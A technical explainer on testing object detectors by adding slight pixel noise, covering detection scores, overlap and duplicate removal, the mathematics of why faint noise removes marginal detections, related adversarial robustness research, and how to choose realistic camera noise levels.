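# Testing object detectors with small image noise

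## The test in outline, and how detectors report objects

An object detector is a model, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns boxes around the people, vehicles, signs or other things in it. Driverless cars, surveillance cameras and factory robots depend on detectors. A detector that performs well on average can still miss particular objects for reasons nobody has noticed, and noise testing is one way to look for such failures. An engineer runs the detector twice on the same footage, first as recorded and then with slight random noise added to the pixels, and looks at which detections change.

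Suppose a car's front camera records a pedestrian. The detector draws a box around her, labels it "person" and gives it a score of 0.56. An engineer then shifts every pixel value in the frame up or down by a random amount, typically about 1% of the range from black to white. A person comparing the two frames sees no difference, but the box now scores 0.47. The software discards every box below 0.5, so the pedestrian disappears from the output. This example is invented, but in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) found that person detection could collapse after changes that people barely perceive. The examples they picture involve blur and haze rather than pixel noise.

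### What a detector returns

Each detection consists of a box (four numbers that give its position and size in the image), a class such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score can differ from the probability that the box is right. Among boxes with a score of 0.8, the share that are correct is close to 80% for some detectors, but it could be 60% or 95% for others.

Detectors produce many boxes with low scores, so the engineer sets a threshold and the software discards every box that scores below it. A detection's margin is its score minus the threshold, which was 0.06 for the pedestrian in the recorded frame. Lowering the threshold lets through more false positives, which are boxes around things that are not there, while raising it causes more false negatives, which are real objects left without a box. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2020), in *Perception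 Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)*, gives examples of both for a self-driving car. His false positive is a pattern of cracks in the pavement that looks like an obstacle and could cause a panic stop, and his false negative is a pedestrian the car fails to register and so can hardly avoid. He places wrong classes somewhere between the two. A car should hit neither a wheelchair nor a bicycle, but they move differently, so confusing them can make the car mispredict where the object will go next.

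To decide whether two boxes belong to the same object, engineers measure their overlap, usually called intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, suppose two boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the second is 10 pixels to the right of the first. They share a strip of 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Each box has an area of 4,000 pixels, so together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. Their overlap is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. Identical boxes have an overlap of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an overlap of 0. Shifting a box by a quarter of its width lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.6 in this example, so 0.6 is a closer fit than it may sound. Many benchmarks accept a box as correct if it has the right class and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the box a human drew.

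A detector usually proposes several boxes for one object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The software takes the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose overlap with it exceeds a set limit, and then repeats this with the best box that remains. If the two boxes above scored 0.9 and 0.7 and the limit were 0.5, the software would delete the second. This is usually the right result, but the boxes of two people walking close together can overlap just as much, and then one person is left without a box. Some newer detectors learn to return a single box per object and skip this step.

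The standard measure of a detector's overall performance is average precision (AP), which is calculated on images where humans have already drawn the correct boxes. At a given threshold, precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Lowering the threshold raises recall and tends to reduce precision. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, a number from 0 to 1, which benchmarks calculate for each class and then average. AP is useful for comparing detectors, but it can almost completely hide a particular failure. If one person in 200 in the test images wears a yellow jacket, a detector could miss everyone in a yellow jacket and lose very little AP.

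### The five steps

A basic noise test goes like this:

1. Run the detector on the images as recorded and save every box with its class and score. This is the baseline run.
2. Copy each image and add pixel noise to the copy, meaning random changes that carry no information about the scene. The common choice is Gaussian noise, a separate random number for each colour value of each pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve is the noise level, σ. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.01 means that about two-thirds of the changes are smaller than 1% of the full range.
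3. Run the same detector, with the same threshold and settings, on the copies. This is the noisy run.
4. Pair up the boxes from the two runs by class and overlap. A baseline box with no partner is a lost detection and a noisy-run box with no partner is an added detection. Some boxes also change class or move. All of these count as unstable detections.
5. Have a person look at the unstable detections, decide which of them point to real errors, and check whether the errors have something in common.

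The first four steps can be done without knowing what is in the images. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. When nobody can say what the correct output is, they test whether two outputs are related as they should be. Here, the detections should stay the same after a change to the image that doesn't alter the scene.

Changes other than noise also fit this scheme. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pasted an extra object into real photographs and compared the results with those for the original pictures, which revealed tens of thousands of wrong results from commercial detection services. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) makes small, local changes to the images in which a robot looks for screws, searching for the smallest changes that make the detector fail. It compares this search with random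 trials and counts missed, misclassified and misplaced screws. It also adds consistency checks to catch problems short of failure, such as when the detector still finds the screw but the box has shifted far to one side.

This kind of test measures how stable the detector's output is, not how often it is correct. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) also separates the two, first evaluating how accurate a pedestrian detector is and then how stable its performance remains as the video gets worse. A lost detection is therefore not necessarily a false negative. The noise has caused a miss if the baseline box enclosed a pedestrian, but losing the box is an improvement if it enclosed a litter bin that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. The comparison in step 4 gives the same result in both cases, which is why step 5 needs a person.

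### Why unlabelled footage is attractive

The ordinary way to find a detector's errors is to compare its boxes with labels, which take a lot of human work to produce. Ansys (2020), an engineering software company that sells a testing tool of this type, says that one hour of driving footage takes roughly 800 hours to label. The figure seems to be older than that. MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*, a repost of an EE Times article, credits it to Carol Reiley, co-founder of the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, which was working on ways to speed up labelling. Both companies had a commercial interest in the problem, but the figure is at least plausible. At 30 frames a second, an hour of footage contains 108,000 frames, so 800 hours allows about 27 seconds for each, and a busy street can easily have a dozen objects to box. Software that suggests the boxes has probably reduced the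 time since.

Labelling everything a fleet records would be impractical even if the figure were much lower. A hundred cars each filming for eight hours a day produce 800 hours of footage daily. At the quoted rate, labelling one day's footage would take 640,000 hours, or about 320 years of full-time work for one person. Developers therefore label a small part and store the rest. A noise test can use computing time to search the stored footage and pick out frames for someone to look at.

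The test produces a list of candidates, and the reviewer still has to judge each one. Measuring the detector's AP, or how many pedestrians it misses overall, still requires labelled images.

### Where the method comes from

Long before neural-network detectors existed, software testers were feeding programs random data to see what broke, a method called fuzz testing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a more selective tool, Ballista, which calls operating-system functions with values from a short list of awkward ones, such as the largest possible integer or a "not a number" code. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ballista was used to test 30 systems, including several versions of Windows, and that most had failure rates above 10%. In 57 cases, a single bad call could crash the entire operating system.

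The same paper describes the successor for robots, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), which the team developed at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC). ASTAA intercepts messages between a robot's components while the robot is running, changes one field to an abnormal value and passes the rest on unchanged. The Robotics Institute's project page, *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems*, lists out-of-range sensor readings and inputs that lead to division by zero among the values it can insert. Over five years the team tried ASTAA on 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries and found hundreds of bugs, including one that let an unmanned ground vehicle exceed its safety-critical speed limit.

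Failures in these tests are fairly clear. The program crashes or hangs, or the robot breaks a predefined rule, such as staying still while the emergency stop is engaged. Detectors are harder to judge because they run normally on a noisy image and return a well-formed list of boxes, whether or not the boxes are correct. The tester therefore needs to compare the output with either correct labels or the detector's own output on the clean image.

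Early work on noise and neural networks tested image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture and draw no boxes. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four classifiers on 10,000 photographs under blur, noise, low contrast and two kinds of compression. Noise and blur did the most harm. In one example, a classifier that had correctly named a Persian cat called it a chow-chow, a breed of dog, after noise with a variance of 50 was added. Dodge and Karam do not state the scale, but the numbers only make sense if pixel values run from 0 to 255, which makes σ about 7, or 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Near the top of their range, with σ at 90 (about 0.35), average accuracy fell below 20% on pictures that people could still recognise easily. That much noise is plainly visible, so the cat example is more relevant to a test that uses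 faint noise, although it is only one image.

The Pittsburgh group combined the two lines of work. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) covers ASTAA, then experiments at NREC with corrupted camera images, and then Hologram, a product of Edge Case Research. Koopman founded that company in 2014 with Michael Wagner, another member of the ASTAA team. Hologram, introduced in 2018, runs unlabelled footage twice and compares the results, much like the five steps above. Accounts differ on how it changes the images between runs. Ansys mentions blurring and sharpening, while Koopman's abstract for a 2019 keynote refers to "modest amounts of noise".

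### Tools available now

A short program can add Gaussian noise to an image, so the test does not require a special tool. Ready-made tools make it easier to keep the noise consistent and try many levels in a row. One well-documented example is the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), developed by the American software company Kitware with funding from the US Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It is free under the Apache 2.0 licence and has reached version 1.1.0.

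The release notes for NRTK's *v1.0.0*, its first stable version, list 27 ways to alter an image. Five add noise: Gaussian, speckle, and three that turn scattered pixels white, black or a mix of both. Most of the others imitate the effects of lenses, sensors, weather or camera movement. This version handles only still images, with video support planned for later releases, so a tester with driving footage would extract the frames first. NRTK can also use Albumentations, a popular library of image alterations. Kitware has kept its own copy of that library since October 2025, and version 2.3.0 of the copy was released in May 2026, according to PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages.

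NRTK does not cover all five steps in the form given here. Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data* describes a workflow of loading a model and a dataset, altering the images by increasing amounts and plotting how accuracy declines. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) apply it to an aerial object detector in a webinar of the same title. The workflow requires labels because it measures accuracy. On unlabelled footage, a tester could use NRTK to add the noise but would have to match the boxes from the two runs separately. Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2025) says the toolkit helps users find where they need deeper evaluation but does not replace testing under operational conditions.

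According to its release notes, NRTK *v1.0.4* fixed a bug in the ordering of one type of detection dataset that could give images the wrong names. With earlier versions, a test that pairs two runs image by image could therefore match boxes from different scenes and report them as unstable detections.

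## Why slight noise can change a detection

The pedestrian in the first example scored 0.56 on the recorded frame and 0.47 on a noisy copy that looked the same. A simplified detector shows how that can happen. Suppose it calculates the score of a box as a weighted sum of pixel values:

s = w·x + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one term for each pixel value. Brightening a pixel raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

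Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value changes the score by w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …, where εᵢ is the noise on pixel i. The average change is zero because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. The variances of independent terms add, so the change has variance σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …) and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …) is the length of w. The scores of many noisy copies of the image therefore form a bell curve around the original score.

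A detection with margin m disappears when the noise lowers its score by more than m. The probability of this is

P(lost) = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The pedestrian's margin was 0.06. If σ‖w‖ is 0.03, her margin is 2 standard deviations and each noisy copy has a 2.3% chance of losing her. If σ‖w‖ is 0.12, her margin is only 0.5 standard deviations and the chance is 31%.

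The chance of losing a detection can rise much faster than the noise level. Doubling σ reduces a margin of 2 standard deviations to 1, which raises the chance from 2.3% to 16%. The same reasoning applies to added detections. A box that scores 0.47 on the recorded frame is 0.03 below the threshold, so if σ‖w‖ is 0.03, it will appear in 16% of the noisy copies.

In a real network, the gradient takes the place of the fixed weights w. It measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel value, and it differs from image to image. So even if two pedestrians both score 0.56, slight noise may change one score more than the other.

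### Random noise and the worst disturbance

Random noise moves the score so little because about as many pixels push it up as push it down, and most of these effects cancel. Someone who knows the weights can avoid this cancellation by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Researchers call this an adversarial attack.

The size of the difference depends on the number of pixel values, n. A box of 100 × 100 pixels with three colour values each has n = 30,000. The length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, which for random noise is close to σ√n. The most damaging disturbance of that length points in the opposite direction to w and lowers the score by σ√n‖w‖. This is √n, or about 173, times the standard deviation of the score change caused by random noise. To overcome a margin of 2 standard deviations, a designed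 disturbance therefore needs to be only 2/173, or about 1.2%, as long as the noise.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already derived this square-root gap for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to classifiers with curved decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the set of images for which two classes tie for the classifier's highest score. The equivalent for a detector is the set of images for which a box scores exactly at the threshold. Fawzi and his co-authors measured a boundary's curvature by the largest ball that fits against it on either side without crossing it. They proved that if the boundary is flat enough compared with its distance from the image, a disturbance in a random direction must be roughly √n times as long as the shortest label-changing disturbance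 to change the label.

The paper also covers disturbances that are partly random. If an attacker receives a random set of k directions and can combine them in the most damaging way, the disturbance has to be √(n/k) times as long as the worst one, rather than √n times. When k is 1% of n, that is only ten times as long.

Their measurements on four image classifiers, averaged over 1,000 images each, came within 10% of this prediction. The measurements did not go below k = 1% of n, so they do not directly test fully random noise. The only illustration of fully random noise is a photograph of a cauliflower, which a network labelled as an artichoke once the noise was strong enough. That noise was plainly visible, while the worst-case disturbance that had the same effect was not. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) later derived the √n relation for Gaussian noise,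 again for boundaries that are nearly flat close to the image.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to convert an error rate in noise into a distance to the nearest error. If a classifier with a flat boundary gets a share μ of an image's noisy copies wrong, the nearest image it gets wrong is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If it gets 1% of the copies wrong at σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, the noisy copies lie about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

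Ford and his co-authors checked this on several networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then ran a gradient-based search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to the formula's prediction.

This means that if a detection is lost in even 1% of noisy copies, a very small change to the image must be enough to remove it. Keeping the detection in every copy is only weak evidence of robustness, because a designed disturbance far smaller than the noise might still remove it.

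### Where real networks depart from the linear model

Applying the formula to one kind of error can miss a much closer error of another kind, as one of Ford's examples shows. A network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur.

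The linear model also becomes less accurate as the noise gets stronger. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derived a version of the formula for many classes and checked it by classifying 10,000 noisy copies of each image. The formula was most accurate at low noise levels, because a curved boundary is nearly flat only over short distances.

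Curvature can also shift the average score. To a first approximation, the shift is σ²/2 times the sum of the score's second derivatives, one for each pixel value. The shift grows with σ² and the random spread grows with σ, so the spread is larger at low noise levels, but the shift can exceed it at higher ones. If a pedestrian's score drops below 0.56 on nearly every noisy copy instead of scattering around that value, the linear model no longer describes the score well.

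Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and designed disturbances. They trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For the median pair, a simple attack could change the label of about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random disturbances on each of these images. At least one disturbance changed the label for 0.17% of the images when the disturbances were up to twice as long as the attack, 2.6% at up to five times the length, and 41% at up to ten times. On ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, only 2.5% of images changed label at ten times the length for one standard network and 1.4% for another.

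These results support the view that random noise misses most of what an attack can find. However, 41% is far more than a flat boundary would allow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random disturbance ten times as long as the attack moves the image towards the boundary with a standard deviation of 10/√3,072, or 0.18 attack lengths. Crossing the boundary would take 5.5 standard deviations, so 2,000 attempts would change the label of only about 3 images in 100,000. Curved boundaries could explain the difference, and the attack may also have missed the shortest route. If the boundary were only half an attack length away, nearly every image would change label within 2,000 attempts.

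### What detectors add

These experiments used classifiers. A detector scores each candidate box in a similar way, but its later steps can make a small change in score much more noticeable. The simplest example is the threshold, below which the detector discards a box. If the threshold is 0.5 and noise lowers two pedestrians' scores by 0.04, the detector still reports the one that scored 0.93 but misses the one that scored 0.52.

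Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes, can cause larger changes. A detector may propose two boxes for the same cyclist, scoring 0.81 and 0.80, with the second a little to the right of the first. If noise reverses their order, this step keeps the second box instead of the first, and the cyclist's box appears to jump even though neither score has changed much.

A detection with a large margin can disappear in the same step. For example, two people standing close together might each have a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. If one box is 14 pixels to the right of the other, their overlap is 26/54, or 0.48. With a suppression limit of 0.5, both boxes survive. If noise moves one box one pixel closer, the overlap becomes 27/53, or 0.51, and the software deletes the lower-scoring box. That box could have scored 0.8 in both runs. The formula for P(lost) does not cover this,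 because the score never came near the threshold.

Detections of small objects should be less stable because the noise averages out over fewer pixels. Suppose each pixel on a pedestrian contributes equally to her margin. The margin then grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the spread caused by noise grows only with its square root. At four times the distance, a pedestrian who covered 40 × 100 pixels covers 10 × 25, one-sixteenth as many, so her margin, measured in standard deviations, falls to a quarter. If it falls from 8, where noise would almost never cause a miss, to 2, the detector misses her in 2.3% of the noisy copies. A trained detector may not weight pixels equally, so this calculation suggests that small objects are less stable but doesn't estimate by how much.

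### Noise in one place and errors in another

Noise can also affect detections some distance away. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) pasted objects into photographs and found that detections far from the pasted object sometimes changed. It suggests that this happens because detectors score a box partly from image features outside it, and because duplicate removal can pass a change from one box to another. If the pasted object hides an object the detector had found, the hidden object's box disappears, and a neighbouring box that it had suppressed may come back and suppress another.

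In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) searched for such long-distance effects using noise too faint to notice. They wanted noise that was weak and far from the affected object but still caused errors. Since these aims conflict, they used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. It starts with a set of noise patterns, combines and alters them at random, and favours patterns that no other pattern beats on every goal.

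They ran the search on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, with 25 models each of two detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR. YOLOv5 is a convolutional detector, which builds its features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. DETR is a transformer, whose attention mechanism lets every part of the image influence every other part. Noise on one half of the image could change the detections on the other half, and the DETR models were more susceptible.

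The study is good evidence that noise in one part of an image can affect a detection in another, so the cause of a lost detection may lie outside its box. But the algorithm selected these patterns for the damage they did, so the study does not show how often random noise would have this effect. An ordinary noise test cannot show this either, because it adds noise everywhere at once.

In convolutional detectors, too, pixels far from an object can affect whether it is detected. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) designed image patches that stopped a YOLO detector from finding objects of a chosen class without touching any of those objects. Training the detector to rely less on an object's surroundings made it more robust to these patches.

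Later results conflict with the Butterfly Effect study on which type of detector is more fragile. In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), a transformer resisted the attacks better than the other detectors tested. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that its patches suppressed detections in 77.5% of cases for YOLOv5 and 89.7% for Faster R-CNN, both convolutional, but in 59.1% for the transformer YOLOS. The choice of attack may explain part of this difference. According to Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025), earlier methods either worked only on convolutional detectors or were weak against transformers, while their attention-focused method works on both. The attack in *Corrupting Attention* (2026) disturbs the attention mechanism directly, with changes too small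 to see, and makes the detections of DETR-type models collapse. These rankings may not hold for random noise, because they all come from deliberately designed disturbances.

### Does an unstable detection point to missing training data?

Noise testing would be especially useful if unstable detections showed developers which training images to add. A patent application, *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems* (2023), relies on this idea. It describes a system that compares a detector's results on original and altered data, sends the scenes with suspected weaknesses to human labellers and retrains the detector on them. The inventors believe the detector has "not been well trained to process" these scenes and expect them to be more useful as training data than scenes picked at random or by human judgement, but this is not an experimental result.

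The first half of the argument is plausible. A detector trained on few examples of people in yellow jackets will probably give them lower scores, so their margins will be small and noise will remove some of these detections. But the reverse inference, from a small margin to a shortage of examples, is weaker. A pedestrian may be far away, in a dark street, or half hidden by a parked car. In each case the image contains less evidence that she is there, so a score of 0.55 may be reasonable. It is the right score if 55 out of 100 such shapes are people. More training images might help the detector use the evidence better, but they cannot add detail that the camera did not record.

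Some evidence for this comes from classifiers. Han and colleagues found that the images most sensitive to noise tended to show objects of a similar colour to their background, while the most stable images were bright and had strong contrast. They also found that a CIFAR-10 network was much more stable on frogs than on aeroplanes. A shortage of aeroplane images cannot explain this difference, because CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images for every class, although particular kinds of aeroplane might still be rare.

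*ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that varies the context of individual objects, found that changing the context can suppress detections. A familiar object could therefore also have a small margin because of its surroundings.

The detector may instead have been trained on enough examples of the object but none with noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with Gaussian noise added to its existing training images, using no new photographs. Its average accuracy on noisy test images was 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for the version trained without it. Some unstable detections may likewise reflect a general sensitivity to noise rather than a kind of object missing from the training data.

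Suppose a detector finds 1,000 pedestrians. Of these, 100 are of a type that is rare in the training data, and noise makes 40 of them unstable. Another 300 are distant, dim or half hidden, and 90 of those are unstable. The remaining 600 are common and easy to see, and 12 are unstable. Only 40 of the 142 unstable detections, or 28%, then come from a training gap, though that is still nearly three times the 10% expected in a random sample of the detections. With numbers like these, the test would be a good way to choose scenes for review, but most unstable detections would not reveal a training gap.

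Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that very different conditions can produce the same error. A detector might miss a stop sign because someone has placed an adversarial patch in the scene, or because it has never been trained on a similar sign. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the training data lacked similar signs, an obvious response is to add examples. For adversarial patches, Abrecht and colleagues suggest training on adversarial examples or combining the camera with other sensors. The patent application also allows for weaknesses that retraining does not fix, in which case the developers would have to change the model itself.

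## Choosing the noise and its strength

The calculations so far are for Gaussian noise added to the finished image. Testers also use other kinds of noise, and some add noise to the sensor data before the camera processes it. Common strengths range from σ = 0.01, which is hard to see, to σ = 0.38, which hides much of the picture. The kind of noise, the stage at which it is added, and its strength all affect which detections change.

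### The usual kinds of noise

In the formulas below, x is one colour value of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and y is the same value with noise.

- Gaussian noise: y = x + ε, where ε has standard deviation σ, as in the basic test. The noise is equally strong in dark and bright areas.
- Shot (Poisson) noise: y = k/c, where k is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean cx. It imitates the random arrival of photons, and c is the average number of photons that makes full brightness. The standard deviation is √(x/c), so the noise is stronger in bright areas, and a smaller c makes it stronger everywhere.
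- Impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise: a random share p of the values become 0 or 1, with equal chances, and the rest stay as they were.
- Speckle noise: y = x + xε. The noise is proportional to the brightness, so black stays black.

*RoHOI* (2025) is a robustness benchmark for models that detect how people interact with objects. It attributes Gaussian noise to sensor imperfections such as heat and rounding, shot noise to photon counting, and salt-and-pepper noise to faulty sensors or transmission errors.

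When the noise is faint, its exact distribution should make little difference. In the linear model, the change in a score is the sum of thousands of small random terms. Such a sum follows a bell curve even if the individual terms don't, so only their variance matters. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for 21 image classifiers. It measures noise strength by visual change, which runs from 0 (an identical image) to 1 (all visual information lost). The classifiers did about equally well with Gaussian noise and uniform noise (equally likely to take any value in a fixed range) until the visual change reached 0.8, beyond which they did better with uniform noise. Impulse noise could behave differently even at low levels, because it changes a few values by a large amount and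 the linear model holds only for small changes.

### What a real camera produces

Each pixel of a camera sensor converts incoming photons into electrons. If a pixel collects S electrons on average, the actual count varies from frame to frame with variance S. Reading out the count adds further noise, whose standard deviation r engineers call the read noise. The two are independent, so their variances add:

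variance = S + r²

signal-to-noise ratio = S / √(S + r²)

In a sensor with 5 electrons of read noise, a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has a variance of 10,025 and a standard deviation of about 100, so its signal-to-noise ratio is close to 100. A dark pixel with 100 electrons has a variance of 125 and a standard deviation of 11.2, which gives a ratio of about 9. At 10 electrons, the ratio is only 1.7, and most of the variance comes from the read noise.

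*Control Architecture and Design for a Multi-robotic Visual Servoing System* (2025) describes this as the Poisson-Gaussian model and notes that photon noise is nearly Gaussian when counts are large. The variance of photon noise still depends on brightness, so using one σ for the whole frame is a simplification even in good light.

### Raw sensor data or the finished image

The numbers above describe raw data, which a detector rarely receives. The camera first processes the data in steps that include demosaicing, denoising, white balancing and tone mapping (*Raw or Cooked?*, 2023), and the camera or recorder usually compresses the result. Noise that was independent from pixel to pixel in the raw data is no longer independent after these steps.

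Demosaicing is the clearest example of how processing correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. Each sensor pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour, so the software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. If it fills in a missing green value with the average of four neighbours, the estimate has half the noise of a measured value and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the four. The noise therefore appears as small blotches. Denoising then removes some of it, and compression tends to discard the finest grain.

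Tone mapping changes where the noise is strongest. Suppose white corresponds to 20,000 electrons on the sensor described above. In the raw data, a patch with 10,000 electrons has nine times as much noise as a patch with 100. If the camera then raises every value to the power 1/2.2, a common way to brighten shadows, the noise becomes about 0.8 grey levels (out of 255) in the bright patch and 1.2 in the dark one. Later steps can also create new noise, and *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) gives clipping and sharpening as examples.

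Adding independent Gaussian noise to a finished image skips all this, and the result may not resemble the output of any real camera. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022), the real images had estimated noise of less than half a grey level after processing and downsizing. The study's simple Gaussian noise was about 2.5 levels, at least five times as strong.

The difference could affect detections. If a detector gives four neighbouring pixels the same weight, blotchy noise that is identical on all four changes the score by twice as much, on average, as fine-grained noise with the same σ, because noise that is independent at each pixel partly cancels. If the weights are equal in size but alternate between positive and negative, the identical noise cancels completely. A test with fine-grained noise could therefore overstate or understate the effect of the camera's own noise, depending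 on which patterns the detector responds to.

No published study seems to have run the same noise test on a detector both before and after the camera's processing. The closest evidence is about training. In *Rawgment*, Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) trained a person detector on 18,880 mostly easy images and tested it on 2,800 from very dark or high-contrast scenes. To prepare the detector for these scenes, they varied the contrast, brightness and colour of the training images, either before or after the camera's processing. With a minimal processor that applied only a tone curve, AP was 19.3% when they changed the processed images and 40.9% when they changed the raw data. Adjusting the noise to suit the new brightness raised AP to 44.6%.

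Most of that gain comes from more realistic brightness, and only the last 3.7 points come from the noise. The 19.3% may also be unfairly low, because the team had used a different, more elaborate processor to tune the settings for changes made after processing. The same approach reached 45.2% with that processor. The study gives some reason to prefer realistic noise, but it doesn't show how many detections a detector would lose in a test with either kind of noise.

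Simulating the whole camera is the most thorough option. Liu, Shah and colleagues at Stanford University and Ford describe this approach in their slides *Designing scenes to quantify the performance of automotive perception systems*. They simulate the light in a road scene, the lens, the electrons in each pixel and the processing, then run a YOLOv5 detector on the resulting images. The detector found cars at far shorter distances by night than by day. Such a simulation requires detailed information about the lens and sensor, which manufacturers may treat as confidential.

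Testers often have only finished footage. Yoshimura and colleagues describe earlier methods that approximately reverse the camera's processing, add sensor noise and then process the image again. This is worth the effort to predict how the detector will perform at dusk. Gaussian noise added to the finished image is a reasonable start for finding detections that are close to failing, because the noise only has to disturb the scores and doesn't have to look like real camera noise.

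### The levels in the common library

Many robustness benchmarks take their noise from the same code, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted it to images of any size. Their version has 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, each with five severity levels. It is meant only for testing, because the benchmark measures how a detector handles corruptions absent from its training data.

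The machine-learning package YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the original code. For images larger than 64 pixels, it uses these values:

| Level | Gaussian σ | In grey levels | PSNR | Shot noise c | Shot noise at mid-grey | Impulse share p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 22 dB | 60 | 0.09 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 18 dB | 25 | 0.14 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 15 dB | 12 | 0.20 | 9% |
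| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 12 dB | 5 | 0.32 | 17% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 8 dB | 3 | 0.41 | 27% |

The grey levels are 255σ. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a standard measure of image quality, and higher values mean a cleaner image. For Gaussian noise, it equals −20 log₁₀ σ decibels. The shot noise column gives the standard deviation √(0.5/c) for a pixel halfway between black and white. All these conversions ignore clipping.

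The benchmark's mildest level is eight times as strong as σ = 0.01 (2.6 grey levels, 40 dB) and is probably easy to see. Shen and colleagues found that the benchmark's Gaussian noise covers almost none of the visual changes below 0.5, the milder half of their scale. At the strongest level, shot noise with c = 3 allows only four values per colour and turns a white value black 5% of the time. A detector that fails on such images may still handle slight noise well.

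The level number alone doesn't determine the noise strength, because the code uses weaker noise for small images. Level 3 means σ = 0.18 for a normal photograph but 0.08 for an image 32 pixels wide. Testers should therefore state σ as well as the level.

### Setting the strength

If the aim is to imitate a particular camera, the tester can measure its noise. Yoshimura and colleagues filmed a colour chart in bursts of 100 raw frames and calculated the mean and variance of each pixel over time. (Comparing different pixels within one frame would have mixed in uneven brightness caused by the lens.) In their model, a pixel with mean value μ has

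variance = gαμ + g²σ_d² + σ_r²

Here g is the camera's gain, α describes how efficiently the sensor converts photons into a signal, σ_d is the noise that enters before amplification and σ_r is the noise that enters after it. At a fixed gain, a plot of variance against brightness is a straight line whose slope gives α. Measurements at several gains separate the two noise terms. The line fitted the sensor's measurements with an R² of at least 0.98, and two bursts at each gain were enough.

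A tester can use these values to imitate darker footage. Multiplying an image by p to dim it also shrinks its noise, so the result has less noise than a real dark exposure. In electrons, the missing variance is p(1 − p)S + (1 − p²)r². Suppose a pixel's signal S is 1,000 electrons, the read noise r is 5, and the tester wants a tenth of the light (p = 0.1). A real dark exposure would have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, but the dimmed pixel has only 10.25. The tester has to add noise with a variance of 114.75, which is a standard deviation of 10.7 electrons.

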